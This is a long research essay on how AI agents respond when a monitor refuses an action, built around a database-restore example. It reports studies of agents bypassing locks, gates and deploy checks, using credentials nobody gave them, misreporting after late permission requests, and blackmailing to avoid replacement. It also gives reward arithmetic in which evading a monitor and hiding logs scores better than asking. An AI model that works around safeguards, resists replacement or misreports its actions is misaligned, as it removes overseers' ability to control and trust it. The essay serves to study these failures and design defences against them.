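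The judgment-calls study proposes two changes for agents in general, and both could apply to the request form. The agent can give the best argument for each option, including, for example, that the database may only be slow, in which case a restore would destroy good data. Or the system can ask for the engineer's view before it shows the agent's. An engineer who has looked at the graph and typed "database down, cause unknown" has at least formed an opinion, although the 60% who switched sides show that this is only partial protection.

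Finally, the reviewer has to know the system. Anthropic thought that asking users for approval was workable in Claude Code only because a typical user is a developer who can read the commands. But general expertise is not enough, as the analysts and estate agents showed. The controllers had expertise and were also following the same aircraft as the warning system. The nearest equivalent for the restore is an engineer who works on that database and has restored it before.

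Such engineers will become harder to find if the agent does all the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of automation erodes the skills that oversight depends on, and that developers and employers should design against this. This is a position paper, not an experiment, but the concern applies especially to rare actions. If the company restores its database once every two years and the agent always does it, an engineer could work there for a decade without ever restoring it. If engineers practiced a restore by hand on a spare copy every few months, they would keep the skill and see what a normal restore looks like.

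## What do AI agents do after a refusal?

An exception process helps only if the agent uses it. When the monitor refuses the restore, the operations agent can respond in five main ways, and it may try several of them in one run.

| Response | In the restore example |
|---|---|
| Stop and report | The agent ends its run and says that the database is still down because the monitor refused the restore |
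| Ask | It sends the engineer on call an exception request and waits for an answer |
| Use a permitted alternative | It rebuilds the customer records from old order files, using only steps that the company allows |
| Retry | It sends the same restore command again |
| Work around the refusal | It gets the backup into the production database by a route that the monitor doesn't check |

An agent that stops, asks or uses a permitted alternative respects the refusal. Retrying is mostly a waste of time while the monitor's baseline stays the same. A workaround is more serious because the agent gets the refused result without permission, often where the monitor can't see it.

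The coding agents in Boundary-Bench saw only ordinary system errors, so their persistence doesn't show whether they would defy a refusal if they recognized it.

### Alternative or workaround?

It can be hard to tell a permitted alternative from a workaround. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to change a read-only file to add a feature. The project's written rules prohibited editing read-only files or changing their permissions. The agent first tried to unlock the file. Then it reread the rules, left the file alone and put the new code in a different file that it was free to edit.

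If someone locked the file because other programs depend on its exact contents, the agent found a permitted alternative, since the contents stayed the same and the feature works. But the agent made the change the lock was meant to prevent if someone locked the file to keep the program from displaying its data differently before a review next week.

The agent takes the same actions in both cases, so a reader can't tell the cases apart from a log. The agent may not know the reason for the lock either. But it can tell the user where it put the change and why, so the user can object.

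### Agents mostly stop at a clear prohibition

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, measured how coding agents responded to four kinds of boundary, mainly to find out whether a rules file controls an agent or only advises it. A rules file contains written instructions that developers put in a code repository. The study tested Claude Code, Codex, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model.

- **Refused service:** The service the agent was supposed to use refused its request. An older route, marked "do not use", would have finished the job.
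- **Destructive shortcut:** The agent's credential didn't work. A more powerful one lay in a file that the task didn't need, and the documentation described a destructive administrator command.
- **Planted instruction:** Text that the agent had to read told it to send its access token to another address.
- **Planted package:** A file recommended an invented software package for a job that needed none.

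Each agent faced each boundary in five small test projects under three conditions: no rules file, a file that forbade the action, and a neutral file. This gave 45 runs per boundary. In 90 of the runs, covering every boundary except the package one, a gate stood in front of the service. The gate was ordinary software that blocked a fixed list of forbidden requests.

Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of the 90 gated runs. All five runs used OpenCode with DeepSeek, and the gate blocked all 11 of the agents' requests. In three of them, the agent was following the planted instruction, so it wasn't reacting to a refusal. At the two boundaries where something had first failed or refused, agents tried to cross in 2 of 60 gated runs.

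| | Claude Code | Codex | OpenCode with DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped at the refused service and said so (of 15 runs) | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Asked a person before the destructive command (of 15) | 11 | 6 | 11 |
| Reached the service with the powerful credential (of 15) | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Tried to cross a boundary behind the gate (of 30) | 0 | 0 | 5 |

In 44 of 45 runs, the agent stopped at the refused service and said so, although in one of them it had first tried the forbidden route and been blocked by the gate. In the remaining run, which had no gate, the agent used the forbidden route once and disclosed it.

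When a destructive shortcut was available, the agents asked a person in 28 of 45 runs. They ran unattended, so they asked by ending the run with a question. Agents tried the destructive command in only four runs and destroyed nothing in any of them, so in most of the 17 runs without a question, the agent didn't try the command either.

One of those four combined several responses in a single run. OpenCode sent the gate seven forbidden requests, at least two of them with credentials, then gave up and reported that the gate had blocked it every time. A person who read only that final message would learn what had happened, but the agent had still used a powerful credential that nobody had given it for the task.

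These results are encouraging for the restore, since the refused service is the closest of the four boundaries to a monitor's refusal. But the samples are small. Claude Code and Codex made no attempts in 60 gated runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Dhuri set a minimum of 20 runs per condition to draw a conclusion about each boundary and had only 15. Dhuri was also the only person to score the agents' messages, and did some of the scoring after learning which condition each message came from.

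An error in the script that launched the runs was a more serious problem. Dhuri had planned to test agents with the rules file and agents with no file, each with and without the gate, but the script left out the runs without the gate. The study therefore can't show how often those agents would have crossed a boundary if nothing had stopped them, or whether the rules file made a difference. Only the runs with the neutral file had no gate, and in 7 of those 45 the forbidden request reached the service. OpenCode again accounted for six of the seven.

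Dhuri had also turned off the products' own permission prompts, so the results don't describe the agents as most companies would use them.

The rules file may have had some effect on OpenCode, but five runs per condition are too few to establish it. OpenCode used the powerful credential in all five runs without a rules file and in four of five with a neutral one. With a file that forbade unassigned credentials, it tried to use the credential in one of five runs, and the gate blocked the attempt.

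### A refusal can look like a fault

Agents did much worse when the refusal looked like an ordinary technical problem. In what they call a continuation audit, Lim and Neo took 100 recorded sessions of people working with a coding agent, cut each one partway through, and had an AI model write the next user messages and tool results. The tested agent was therefore continuing a real project, which makes it less likely to suspect a test.

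In one scenario, the agent needed to edit a file but got a read-only error. Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro each got around the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 audits. In some runs the agent unlocked the file, and in others it copied the file or recreated its function elsewhere. In one run, Kimi K3 tried six methods.

Those figures probably overstate the problem. A read-only file on a developer's machine has often been locked by accident, and the user had asked for a feature that required editing it, so many human developers would unlock it too.

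Lim and Neo therefore repeated the audits after adding an explicit rule to the project's instructions against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then got around the lock in none of their 100 audits, while Kimi K3 did so in 13. At least for the first two models, the earlier behaviour came mostly from misreading the situation, not from defiance.

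This also helps explain why Dhuri's agents behaved so much better. When a service refuses a request and another route is marked "do not use", the refusal is plainly a restriction. A bare "permission denied" message could come from a restriction or a broken setting, and an agent with a task to finish tends to assume the setting is broken.

The operations agent is especially likely to make this mistake because, during an outage, most errors it meets are faults it is supposed to fix. If the monitor's refusal looks like another "access denied" error, the agent may treat it as part of the outage. This is another reason for the monitor to state its refusals clearly.

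Auto mode's refusals also include an instruction to the agent to respect the boundary in good faith. Anthropic reports that after a wrong refusal the agent "usually finds an alternative path", but gives no figure for how often this happens.

A clear message won't stop every workaround. In one of its 13 failures, Kimi K3 called the rule a hard constraint and then concluded, "I need to work around it." In another audit, which didn't include the explicit rule, GPT-5.6 Terra recognized that someone had protected the file on purpose. It removed the protection anyway and kept working for about sixty more messages without telling the user. It described each step as a routine repair, so a person skimming the log probably wouldn't have noticed.

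One case in Anthropic's incident log follows the same pattern. A command to deploy software failed a preliminary check, and the agent reran it with an option that skips the check. The user might have wanted this if the check was faulty. But such checks are meant to stop bad deployments, and the agent had not asked whether the problem was the check or the deployment.

The audits have their own weaknesses. An AI model wrote the error messages, so no real file was at risk, and another instance of the same model judged the results. Every recorded session came from Claude Code, but none of the tested models was Claude, so each was continuing work in another model's style.

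### Overstepping when nothing blocks the agent

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents exceed their instructions when no monitor refuses anything. Its benchmark, AuthorizationBench, has 286 tasks in areas such as travel, finance and software, expanded from 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions. In one task, a user asks an agent to find the cause of a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent oversteps if it posts to the forum from the user's account.

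The test environment deliberately blocked nothing, so an agent could always finish the task properly and could always take the unauthorized action. Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three software frameworks, totaling 6,864 runs.

Agents took an unauthorized action in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination of model, effort and framework. Every task includes some pressure to overstep, such as a vague instruction or a permitted method that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut, so these aren't rates for everyday work.

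More reasoning made almost no difference to the rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. In individual combinations of model and framework, it rose or fell by up to about six percentage points, but none of these changes was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

In pairs of otherwise matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5%) than when an attacker had planted an instruction (17.6%). A company that tests its agent only against attacks would therefore miss much of the problem.

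The agents could also consult a simulated user, who approved anything within the task and refused anything beyond it. They did so before finishing in 31.8% of runs. Of those runs, 14.0% included an unauthorized action, compared with 21.6% of the rest. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and type of task.

This is a correlation, so asking may not be why agents overstep less. Agents may ask mainly when a task's limits are easy to see, and they would probably overstep less in those tasks anyway. The simulated user also answered at once and never approved an unauthorized action, unlike many people in the experiments on approval. Zhang and colleagues say that studies with real users should come before any causal claim.

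Even if asking accounted for the whole difference and every run had the lower rate, unauthorized actions would fall only from 19.2% to 14.0% of runs, or by about a quarter.

Part of the reason may be that agents can ask about the wrong thing or ask too late. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, found that some agents take an unauthorized action first and then request permission as if they hadn't. When the request fails, the agent may report that it couldn't do the task, even though the action has already succeeded.

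Fayyazi and colleagues examined 1,081 cases in which an agent had exceeded its authorization after reading the fact that made the action unauthorized. The agent's final report was false in 70% of cases where it had asked for permission afterwards, and in 8% of the others. Part of that gap reflects differences between the three models, since one of them often asked late and often misreported whether or not it had asked. When they compared cases within the same model and type of task, a false report was still 2.8 times as likely after a late request.

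If the operations agent did this, the engineer could refuse a restore that had already overwritten the production database, and the agent's report would hide the overwrite. A monitor that holds the restore before it runs prevents this, because the database hasn't been overwritten yet. For any action the monitor doesn't hold, an engineer should check the system's own records before relying on the agent's request.

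### What users report

Unlike experiments, in which researchers choose the situations, users' complaints come from real work, though they are a biased sample of it. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for cases where an agent handled a task in a way the user didn't expect. With the help of a language model, they found 6,623 such failures and sorted them into 23 categories.

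| Reported failure | Number | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Doing work outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Taking a serious action without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Bypassing a security control | 88 | 1.3% |
| Asking when there was no need | 81 | 1.2% |

Users complained more than three times as often about agents failing to ask as about needless questions. These posts are weak evidence that agents ask too seldom, because people are more likely to write about a deleted folder than about a question that wasted ten seconds. Needless questions could be far more common than the table suggests.

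Another reason bypassed controls may go unreported is that users don't notice them. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who more often recalled experiencing kinds of failure that are easy to notice. Of the 17 participants who considered bypassed security controls, 5 had experienced them.

Across the 23 categories, how often a failure appeared on Reddit had essentially no correlation with how many survey participants had experienced it, so the Reddit figures are poor estimates of how common each failure is. Mittal and colleagues used the posts to find out what kinds of failure exist, a purpose the posts suit much better.

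Records of whole sessions avoid some of this bias because they include sessions in which nothing went wrong. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the AI research organization Transluce, covers 8,600 real coding sessions. It reports severe monitor evasion in around 2% of them, or roughly 170. In some cases, agents merged code into a project's main version without authorization or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. The 2% is a share of all sessions, most of which may have included no refusal, so it can't be compared directly with Dhuri's 5 in 90.

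Incident databases show how much damage a bypass can do, but not how common bypasses are, because they collect cases that caused harm or controversy. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 incidents from two such databases. In one from 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was working on a bug with an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed the two-person approval required for production changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. With that much access, Kiro may never have been refused. If so, the lesson is about who gave it the access rather than how agents respond to being blocked.

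### Why nurses worked around barcode checks

People also get around controls, and hospitals have studied why. Many hospitals use barcodes to prevent medication errors. Before giving a drug, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's package, and the software checks that the drug, dose and time are right for that patient.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues examined how nurses used these systems in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008). They watched staff at work, interviewed them, took part in a hospital's analysis of possible failures, and studied logs of overridden checks, according to a 2011 summary of the same title on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site. They identified 15 kinds of workaround and 31 causes.

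Often the barcode check failed even though the nurse had the right drug for the right patient. *Study finds big gaps in barcode safety*, in Today's Hospitalist, lists causes including packages with no barcode, barcodes hidden under another label, dying batteries and unreliable wireless connections. The nurse then had to either delay a drug the patient needed or work around the scanner.

Even when the scanner worked, some nurses saved time by attaching copies of patients' barcodes to computer carts or supply cabinets and scanning those instead of each wristband. The software then recorded a correct match without any evidence that the nurse was beside the right patient. A workaround first used for a valid case can therefore also disable the check for invalid ones.

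*Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*, a plan for a later study, quotes a definition of workarounds as "informal temporary practices for handling exceptions to normal workflow". On this definition, nurses were running their own exception process with nobody to review it. The causes of these workarounds have persisted. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a more recent review of interview studies and similar research, still lists missing or unusable barcodes and inflexible software as obstacles.

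The nearest parallel for an AI agent is one user's account. *Claude Code deny rules* (Bell Main, 2026) describes a rule meant to stop Claude Code from editing a certain folder. Because of a small mistake in how the rule specified the folder, it stopped protecting that folder and began protecting one of the same name in a different project, where the agent had to work.

After the refusal, the agent made its edits by a method the rule didn't cover. It disclosed this at first, and Bell Main told it to carry on. Later it admitted it had got around the rule again, "more than once this session", and should have asked first. The edits were wanted, so the refusals were wrong, as were those faced by a nurse with an unreadable barcode.

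The nurses' explanation is plausible for AI agents but unproven, because one anecdote can't show that wrong refusals cause workarounds. An agent might get around right and wrong refusals equally often, since both keep it from finishing its task. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give agents the same refusal in matched tasks, some where the action is legitimate and some where it isn't, and compare the results. None of these studies did that. Dhuri's gate blocked only forbidden requests, AuthorizationBench blocked nothing, and Lim and Neo varied whether the agent knew about a rule but not whether the rule was appropriate.

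There is also reason to doubt that the evidence about people carries over fully to AI agents. A nurse whose scanner fails every day learns to distrust it. But many agents start each task with no memory of earlier refusals, so they wouldn't learn to distrust a bad monitor this way unless a developer trained them on records of that work. Their habits come mainly from training, which developers can change.

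Wrong refusals would still create many more occasions for workarounds, whatever the agent's reasons. Suppose the operations agent bypasses one refusal in 50, right or wrong. With about 24 refusals a day, it would do so every other day, and about 150 of these workarounds would involve legitimate actions for every one that involved a harmful action. An engineer who investigated them would nearly always find that no harm had been done, might reasonably stop investigating, and would then miss the harmful one.

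## How can an agent be trained to ask for an exception?

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader checks only whether the database has been restored, an agent that evades the monitor to restore it scores as well as one that gets permission first.

### Making it pay to ask

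Suppose a developer trains the operations agent on simulated outages in which the monitor refuses the restore. Finishing the task earns 1, and an honest report of failure earns 0.2. Asking costs 0.05, since it takes up someone's time, and the reviewer approves 60% of requests. If the agent reports honestly after a denial, asking is worth

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.63.

A workaround restores the database 90% of the time and earns nothing when it fails. The grader catches 10% of workarounds and subtracts 1 for each, so a workaround is worth

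0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.80.

Training with these scores would teach the agent to work around the monitor, even though the developer set a penalty for doing so. If the grader caught 30% of workarounds, their average score would fall to 0.60 and asking would score higher. The two options score the same when the grader catches 27%.

In this example, an agent that gets caught still keeps its reward of 1 for finishing. If getting caught also cancelled that reward, asking would be the agent's best choice once the grader caught about 14% of workarounds. A larger penalty has a similar effect, but any penalty for getting caught also gives the agent a reason to hide its workarounds. If the agent learned to delete the log entry for its workaround, cutting detection from 30% back to 10%, the workaround would again be its best choice. During training, the developer can prevent this by recording every action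 somewhere the agent can't reach.

A better exception process also helps. If detection stays at 10%, asking still beats a workaround when the reviewer approves more than about 81% of requests. That target is reasonable when the monitor's refusals are wrong, but a reviewer who meets it by approving everything would also let harmful actions through.

The developer could also give more credit for honest reports of failure. The next table shows what each choice is worth if the grader catches 10% of workarounds.

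| Credit for an honest report of failure | Stop and report | Ask | Work around |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.55 | **0.80** |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.63 | **0.80** |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | **0.83** | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | **0.95** | 0.93 | 0.80 |

With a credit of 0.7, asking is the best option even if detection doesn't improve. But the same credit applies to the agent's other tasks. Suppose a difficult repair that the agent is allowed to make has a 30% chance of success, and the effort reduces its reward by 0.1. Trying is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.69, slightly less than the 0.70 for reporting failure immediately, so the agent would learn to give up. With a credit of 0.95, it would also give up on the restore without asking anyone.

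To avoid this, the developer could reward an honest report with 0.8 only if a reviewer has denied a request or failed to answer it, and with 0.2 otherwise. Asking about the restore would then be worth 0.87, and stopping without asking 0.20. But the agent can exploit this rule with needless requests. Instead of trying the difficult repair, which is worth 0.34, it could request something nobody would grant, such as an unlimited budget, and get 0.75 by reporting honestly after the denial. The grader therefore has to judge whether each request was warranted, which is much harder than checking whether a database has been restored.

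The numbers are invented, and a model in training doesn't calculate expected scores. It does more of whatever scored well, so it may never discover a workaround that would have raised its score. But the more attempts it makes, the less the developer can rely on it not finding one.

### Agents that defer to a mentor

Some theorists have instead designed agents that are built to ask for help, with no reward for asking. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent with a mentor, who can be a person or a program already known to be safe. At each step, the agent decides whether to act itself or let the mentor act on its behalf.

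1. It keeps a set of possible models of the world and updates the probability of each as it observes what happens.
2. It takes the most probable models until together they cover a fixed share of its belief, called β, such as 95%.
3. It works out how much reward each plan would earn in the worst of those models, and prefers the plan whose worst case is best.
4. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. If the mentor would do better in that draw than the agent's own worst case, by more than a random margin, the mentor acts. The mentor also acts if every plan has a worst case of zero.

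Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. Their "Probably Respecting Precedent" theorem covers any event that has never happened and that a computer could recognize within set limits on time and memory. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause such an event unless the mentor has caused it first.

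The database restore illustrates the proof. One of the agent's models matches reality until somebody restores a database, then predicts that all reward will stop forever. No observation can rule this model out before the first restore. If β is large enough, the model stays among those the agent considers, so any plan to restore the database has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore picks another plan, or lets the engineer act if it has no better plan. Once the engineer has restored the database and rewards continue, the agent can discard the model.

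If w is the probability that the agent first gave to that model, the theorem holds with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / w.

If w is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 0.99999. An agent this cautious might also defer on the second restore, since that is a new event too.

This agent asks about a rare action that a frequency-based monitor would refuse. Unlike the quantilizer, it also isn't tied to how often the mentor takes an action. In one example from Cohen and Hutter, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, and heads earns twice as much. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. But if β is close enough to 1, it will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take.

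The proofs assume that the true world and the mentor's true behaviour are both among the models the agent considers. The calculations are too large to run the agent with anything but very simple sets of models. The theorem about deferring describes only the long run, so a company can't use it to predict how soon the questions will become rare.

### How fast can the questions decline?

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) do give a rate in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In their model, each step carries some chance of catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, and the agent tries to get through all the steps without one. The agent never finds out how risky a step was, and it learns only by asking a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation.

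The agent can apply the mentor's answer to similar situations because of an assumption called local generalization. If the mentor's action is right in one situation, taking it in a similar one reduces safety by an amount at most proportional to the distance between the two.

This assumption alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that in the worst case, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of its steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small regions and lets the right action vary independently between them. An agent that seldom asks never gets an answer about most regions, so it has to guess there. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over enough steps a catastrophe becomes almost certain.

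The outlook is much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that an ordinary learning algorithm could pick up when mistakes are harmless. One algorithm for this case mostly follows such a learner and occasionally asks the mentor at random steps to keep the learner accurate. It also asks whenever the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the algorithm plans to take. As the run gets longer, the share of steps on which it asks and its extra risk compared with the mentor both go to zero.

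During an outage, this agent would ask before the restore, but it would also ask before continuing to read logs, because the mentor had read logs only while the database was working. A monitor that checks only whether an action is rare would not flag the log reading.

The total number of questions keeps growing, and the guaranteed decline in their share is slow. If n numbers describe each situation, the proven limit on questions in T steps grows roughly as

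T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

If one number describes the agent's situation, the run has to be 64 times as long to halve the share of steps on which the agent asks a question, and if ten numbers do, it has to be 2^42 (about 4.4 trillion) times as long. These are upper limits for the worst case, and a real agent might need to ask far fewer questions. But describing an outage takes many more than ten numbers, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the operations agent to stop asking soon.

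An agent can avoid catastrophe without accomplishing anything. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) therefore extends the result to agents that must also earn reward where some mistakes are permanent. Under similar assumptions, the agent's average reward shortfall relative to the mentor and its rate of questions both go to zero over time. No such guarantee is possible without a mentor or some other assumption, because an untried action could lead to permanent success or permanent ruin and the agent can't tell which.

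These theories leave out much of what makes exceptions hard in practice. They assume that the mentor always answers, and they measure the burden of asking only by the number of questions. The mentor also chooses the action instead of judging the agent's proposal, so the agent has no chance to persuade the mentor to approve one. And the agent is only about as safe as the mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no almost always safe mentor exists for a high-stakes application, it may be better to avoid the application. By that standard, a company shouldn't let its agent restore databases at 3 a.m. unless an engineer who can judge the restore is available then.

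The frequency-based monitor could help the agent recognize when to ask. The 2024 algorithm needs a measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, and according to the paper that introduced it, existing detectors of unusual inputs could provide one. A monitor that flags new actions is a crude detector of this kind. The company could return the flag to the agent as a reason to ask, and keep blocking the action until someone answers.

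In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) also trained an agent to ask for help. They used simulated robot control tasks in which the agent can get permanently stuck, for instance by pushing an object off a table. The agent learns to recognize and avoid such states, and calls for help if it ends up in one. It needed less practice and fewer interventions than earlier methods. Asking for help after the damage is done is reasonable when the agent has dropped an object, but it would be too late if the agent had overwritten a database.

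### What developers tell their models

Nobody trains a language model with these algorithms. Developers instead write down how they want a model to behave, and they can train it on that text. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, lists checking in "more than necessary for simple agentic tasks" among the habits that make the model annoying and less useful. It also warns against severe or irreversible actions, even if someone asks for them.

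Anthropic's guidance for Claude covers obstacles in long tasks, such as a failed test or a denied permission. Anthropic wants Claude to be especially careful before concluding that a safeguard doesn't apply to its situation. Claude can report that it sees no way to do the task as specified, which Anthropic considers much better than subverting the safeguard.

This passage closes a loophole in Anthropic's summary of the constitution, in which Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine "appropriate" human mechanisms for overseeing AI. An agent could argue that a monitor which blocks an urgent restore isn't appropriate. The monitor would have made a mistake, but a hijacked or confused agent could make the same argument.

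OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec*, puts more weight on agreeing limits beforehand. Under the September 2025 version, an agent must work within an agreed scope that sets out which intermediate goals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause for clarification or approval. This works well for the restore if the company considered restores when it set the scope. Otherwise, the agent has to recognize that the restore is outside the scope and ask for the scope to be widened.

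Microsoft's draft code of conduct has the bluntest rule. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that Microsoft released the 37-page draft in September to guide its models from 2027. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) opened the draft to public consultation, and Microsoft had not yet used it in training.

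All three companies want an agent to accept a refusal it considers mistaken, but they differ in how freely they let it object. Anthropic permits objection most explicitly. Under its constitution, Claude can go along with a request while honestly expressing disagreement, and when it declines to help, it should do so openly, as a "transparent conscientious objector". It should also always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so they can look for help elsewhere. For the operations agent, that would mean telling the engineer that the database is still down because of the monitor, not a missing backup.

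When OpenAI's requirement makes an agent pause for approval, the agent can explain why the action should be allowed. Microsoft's rule covers what the agent must do if nothing else works, so the agent can still ask for an exception first. If nobody grants the exception and the agent fails the task as a result, it has followed the rule.

Anthropic's constitution also forbids creating false urgency to manipulate users against their interests. An agent that exaggerated the harm from an outage to get faster approval would at least come close to breaking that rule, even if the restore turned out to be the right action.

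None of these texts shows how a model behaves. What an agent learned from its scores in training can outweigh a written rule, and an agent can restate a rule correctly and then break it, as Kimi K3 did with the locked file.

### Does training on reasons work?

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports the most relevant training experiments, which tested whether older Claude models behaved better when their training explained the reasons for good behaviour. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, although it had practised only giving advice, not acting.

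Anthropic's longer account of the work describes two kinds of training material: chat transcripts, some of which show an agent using tools, and documents like those used in a model's first phase of training. The documents included fictional stories and direct discussions of who Claude is. A document can explain a principle at length because it doesn't have to follow the turns of a conversation, as a transcript does. Training on documents about the constitution, and on stories of AIs behaving well, also reduced misbehaviour.

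Training directly on cases like those in the test was less useful because it improved the model's score on that test but not on separate audits. Similarly, a developer who trained the operations agent on a thousand refused restores could end up with an agent that asks for an exception when a restore is refused but still works around a refused firewall change.

The findings suggest some easy additions to training. The developer could train the model to advise an engineer whose deployment was blocked by a monitor and who could get around the block with an old password that still works. Training documents could also explain why a monitor refuses rare actions, why most of its refusals are wrong, and why a workaround is still a bad idea even when the agent is sure it is right.

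It is uncertain whether this would produce good exception requests. The experiments measured misbehaviour, and an agent can avoid misbehaving by giving up. They also used older models and fictional dilemmas. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

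### Changing the agent's surroundings

Most companies that use agents can't train the model itself, but they can change the agent's instructions and its surroundings, such as the tools it has and the people it can contact.

Changing the instructions can be very effective, as Lim and Neo's explicit rule about locked files showed. But the effect lasts only while the instruction is present, and their rule prohibited an action without giving the models another way to get a locked file changed.

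Gomez (2025), in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, tested what happens when an agent has a legitimate alternative to causing harm. Gomez borrowed methods that organizations use to stop employees from turning against them, on the theory that people under pressure do less harm if they have a legitimate outlet. In the test scenario, which Anthropic had devised earlier, an AI agent that handles a company's email learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. In Anthropic's original experiments, many models tried to blackmail the executive.

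Gomez tested ten models on variations of this scenario, for a total of 66,600 samples. With no countermeasure, the models used blackmail in 38.7% of samples on average. When the agent could raise its concern through an escalation channel controlled by someone outside the dispute, blackmail fell to 1.2%. Using the channel guaranteed a pause and an independent review. When the agent also received compliance bulletins by email, blackmail fell to 0.85%.

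Gomez achieved this without retraining any of the models. In terms of the earlier example, the guarantee increases the value of asking, which can matter as much as reducing the value of workarounds. The result also suggests that a company should back the channel with a promise it can keep, such as "An engineer will answer within ten minutes", because that gives an agent a better reason to wait than an address that may belong to nobody.

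However, the channel might prevent fewer workarounds than these figures suggest, because the blackmail scenario differs from a refused restore in two ways. The agent in the scenario faced a threat to itself, which the channel paused. A pause doesn't help the operations agent, because the company loses money while the database is down. Blackmail is also plainly wrong, while a workaround often looks like ordinary problem-solving. The study also didn't test how agents behave when they use a channel every day and are usually refused.

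When Claude Code's auto mode refuses an action, it sends the agent an instruction to look for a safer path, but Anthropic's original design has no step in which the agent itself requests an exception. Training an agent to request one would help only if the agent also had a tool for doing so.

### A training set with right and wrong refusals

An agent that has only seen correct refusals may learn that a refusal ends the matter, and one that has only seen wrong refusals may learn that monitors are a nuisance. A training set for this problem needs both, and the agent shouldn't be able to tell them apart from the wording of the refusal. Here is one way to divide 1,000 tasks:

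| Situation | Tasks | What a good agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusal of an important action, with no permitted alternative | 250 | Asks, then follows the answer |
| Wrong refusal, with an easy permitted alternative | 200 | Uses the alternative and reports it |
| Wrong refusal of something trivial | 200 | Leaves it and mentions it in the final report |
| Right refusal | 200 | Stops, or asks if the limits are unclear |
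| Ordinary fault that looks like a refusal | 150 | Repairs the fault |

The training includes trivial refusals because most of the monitor's wrong refusals of the operations agent aren't worth an engineer's time. If every refusal in training mattered, the agent would learn to ask for an exception every time.

The developer can build many of these tasks in matched pairs. In one version of the restore task, the database is gone; in the other, it is only slow, and restoring it would destroy good data. The monitor sends the same refusal in both, so the agent has to investigate before it decides what to request.

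*AuthorizationBench* offers a practical method for building training tasks. For each task, Zhang and colleagues write an "authorization contract" that contains the user's instruction, the criteria for finishing, and the actions that would exceed the instruction. They then vary one feature of the task at a time, such as the setting or the source of pressure, while keeping the contract's structure. A person approves each planned change. Two reviewers checked a sample of 35 tasks; one judged 94% of them well designed and the other 100%. To cover refusals, the developer would add to each contract whether the principal would approve the refused action and whether a permitted alternative exists.

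Training also needs simulated reviewers for the agent to ask. The simulated user in AuthorizationBench replies only when the agent contacts it, and answers questions without volunteering where the limits are. A developer could keep that behaviour but have some requests fail. In the 250 tasks that call for a request, the reviewers might approve 150, deny 50 and never answer the other 50. Some denials should include a reason the agent couldn't have known, such as another engineer having already started a restore. If every request in training succeeded, the agent would get no practice at accepting a denial or reporting that nobody answered.

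Some reviewers should also approve only part of a request. If the agent asks to restore the whole database and the engineer allows one table, the agent has to restore only that table. Other tasks should repeat the same need a week later, when the database is healthy, to check that the agent doesn't treat the old approval as permanent.

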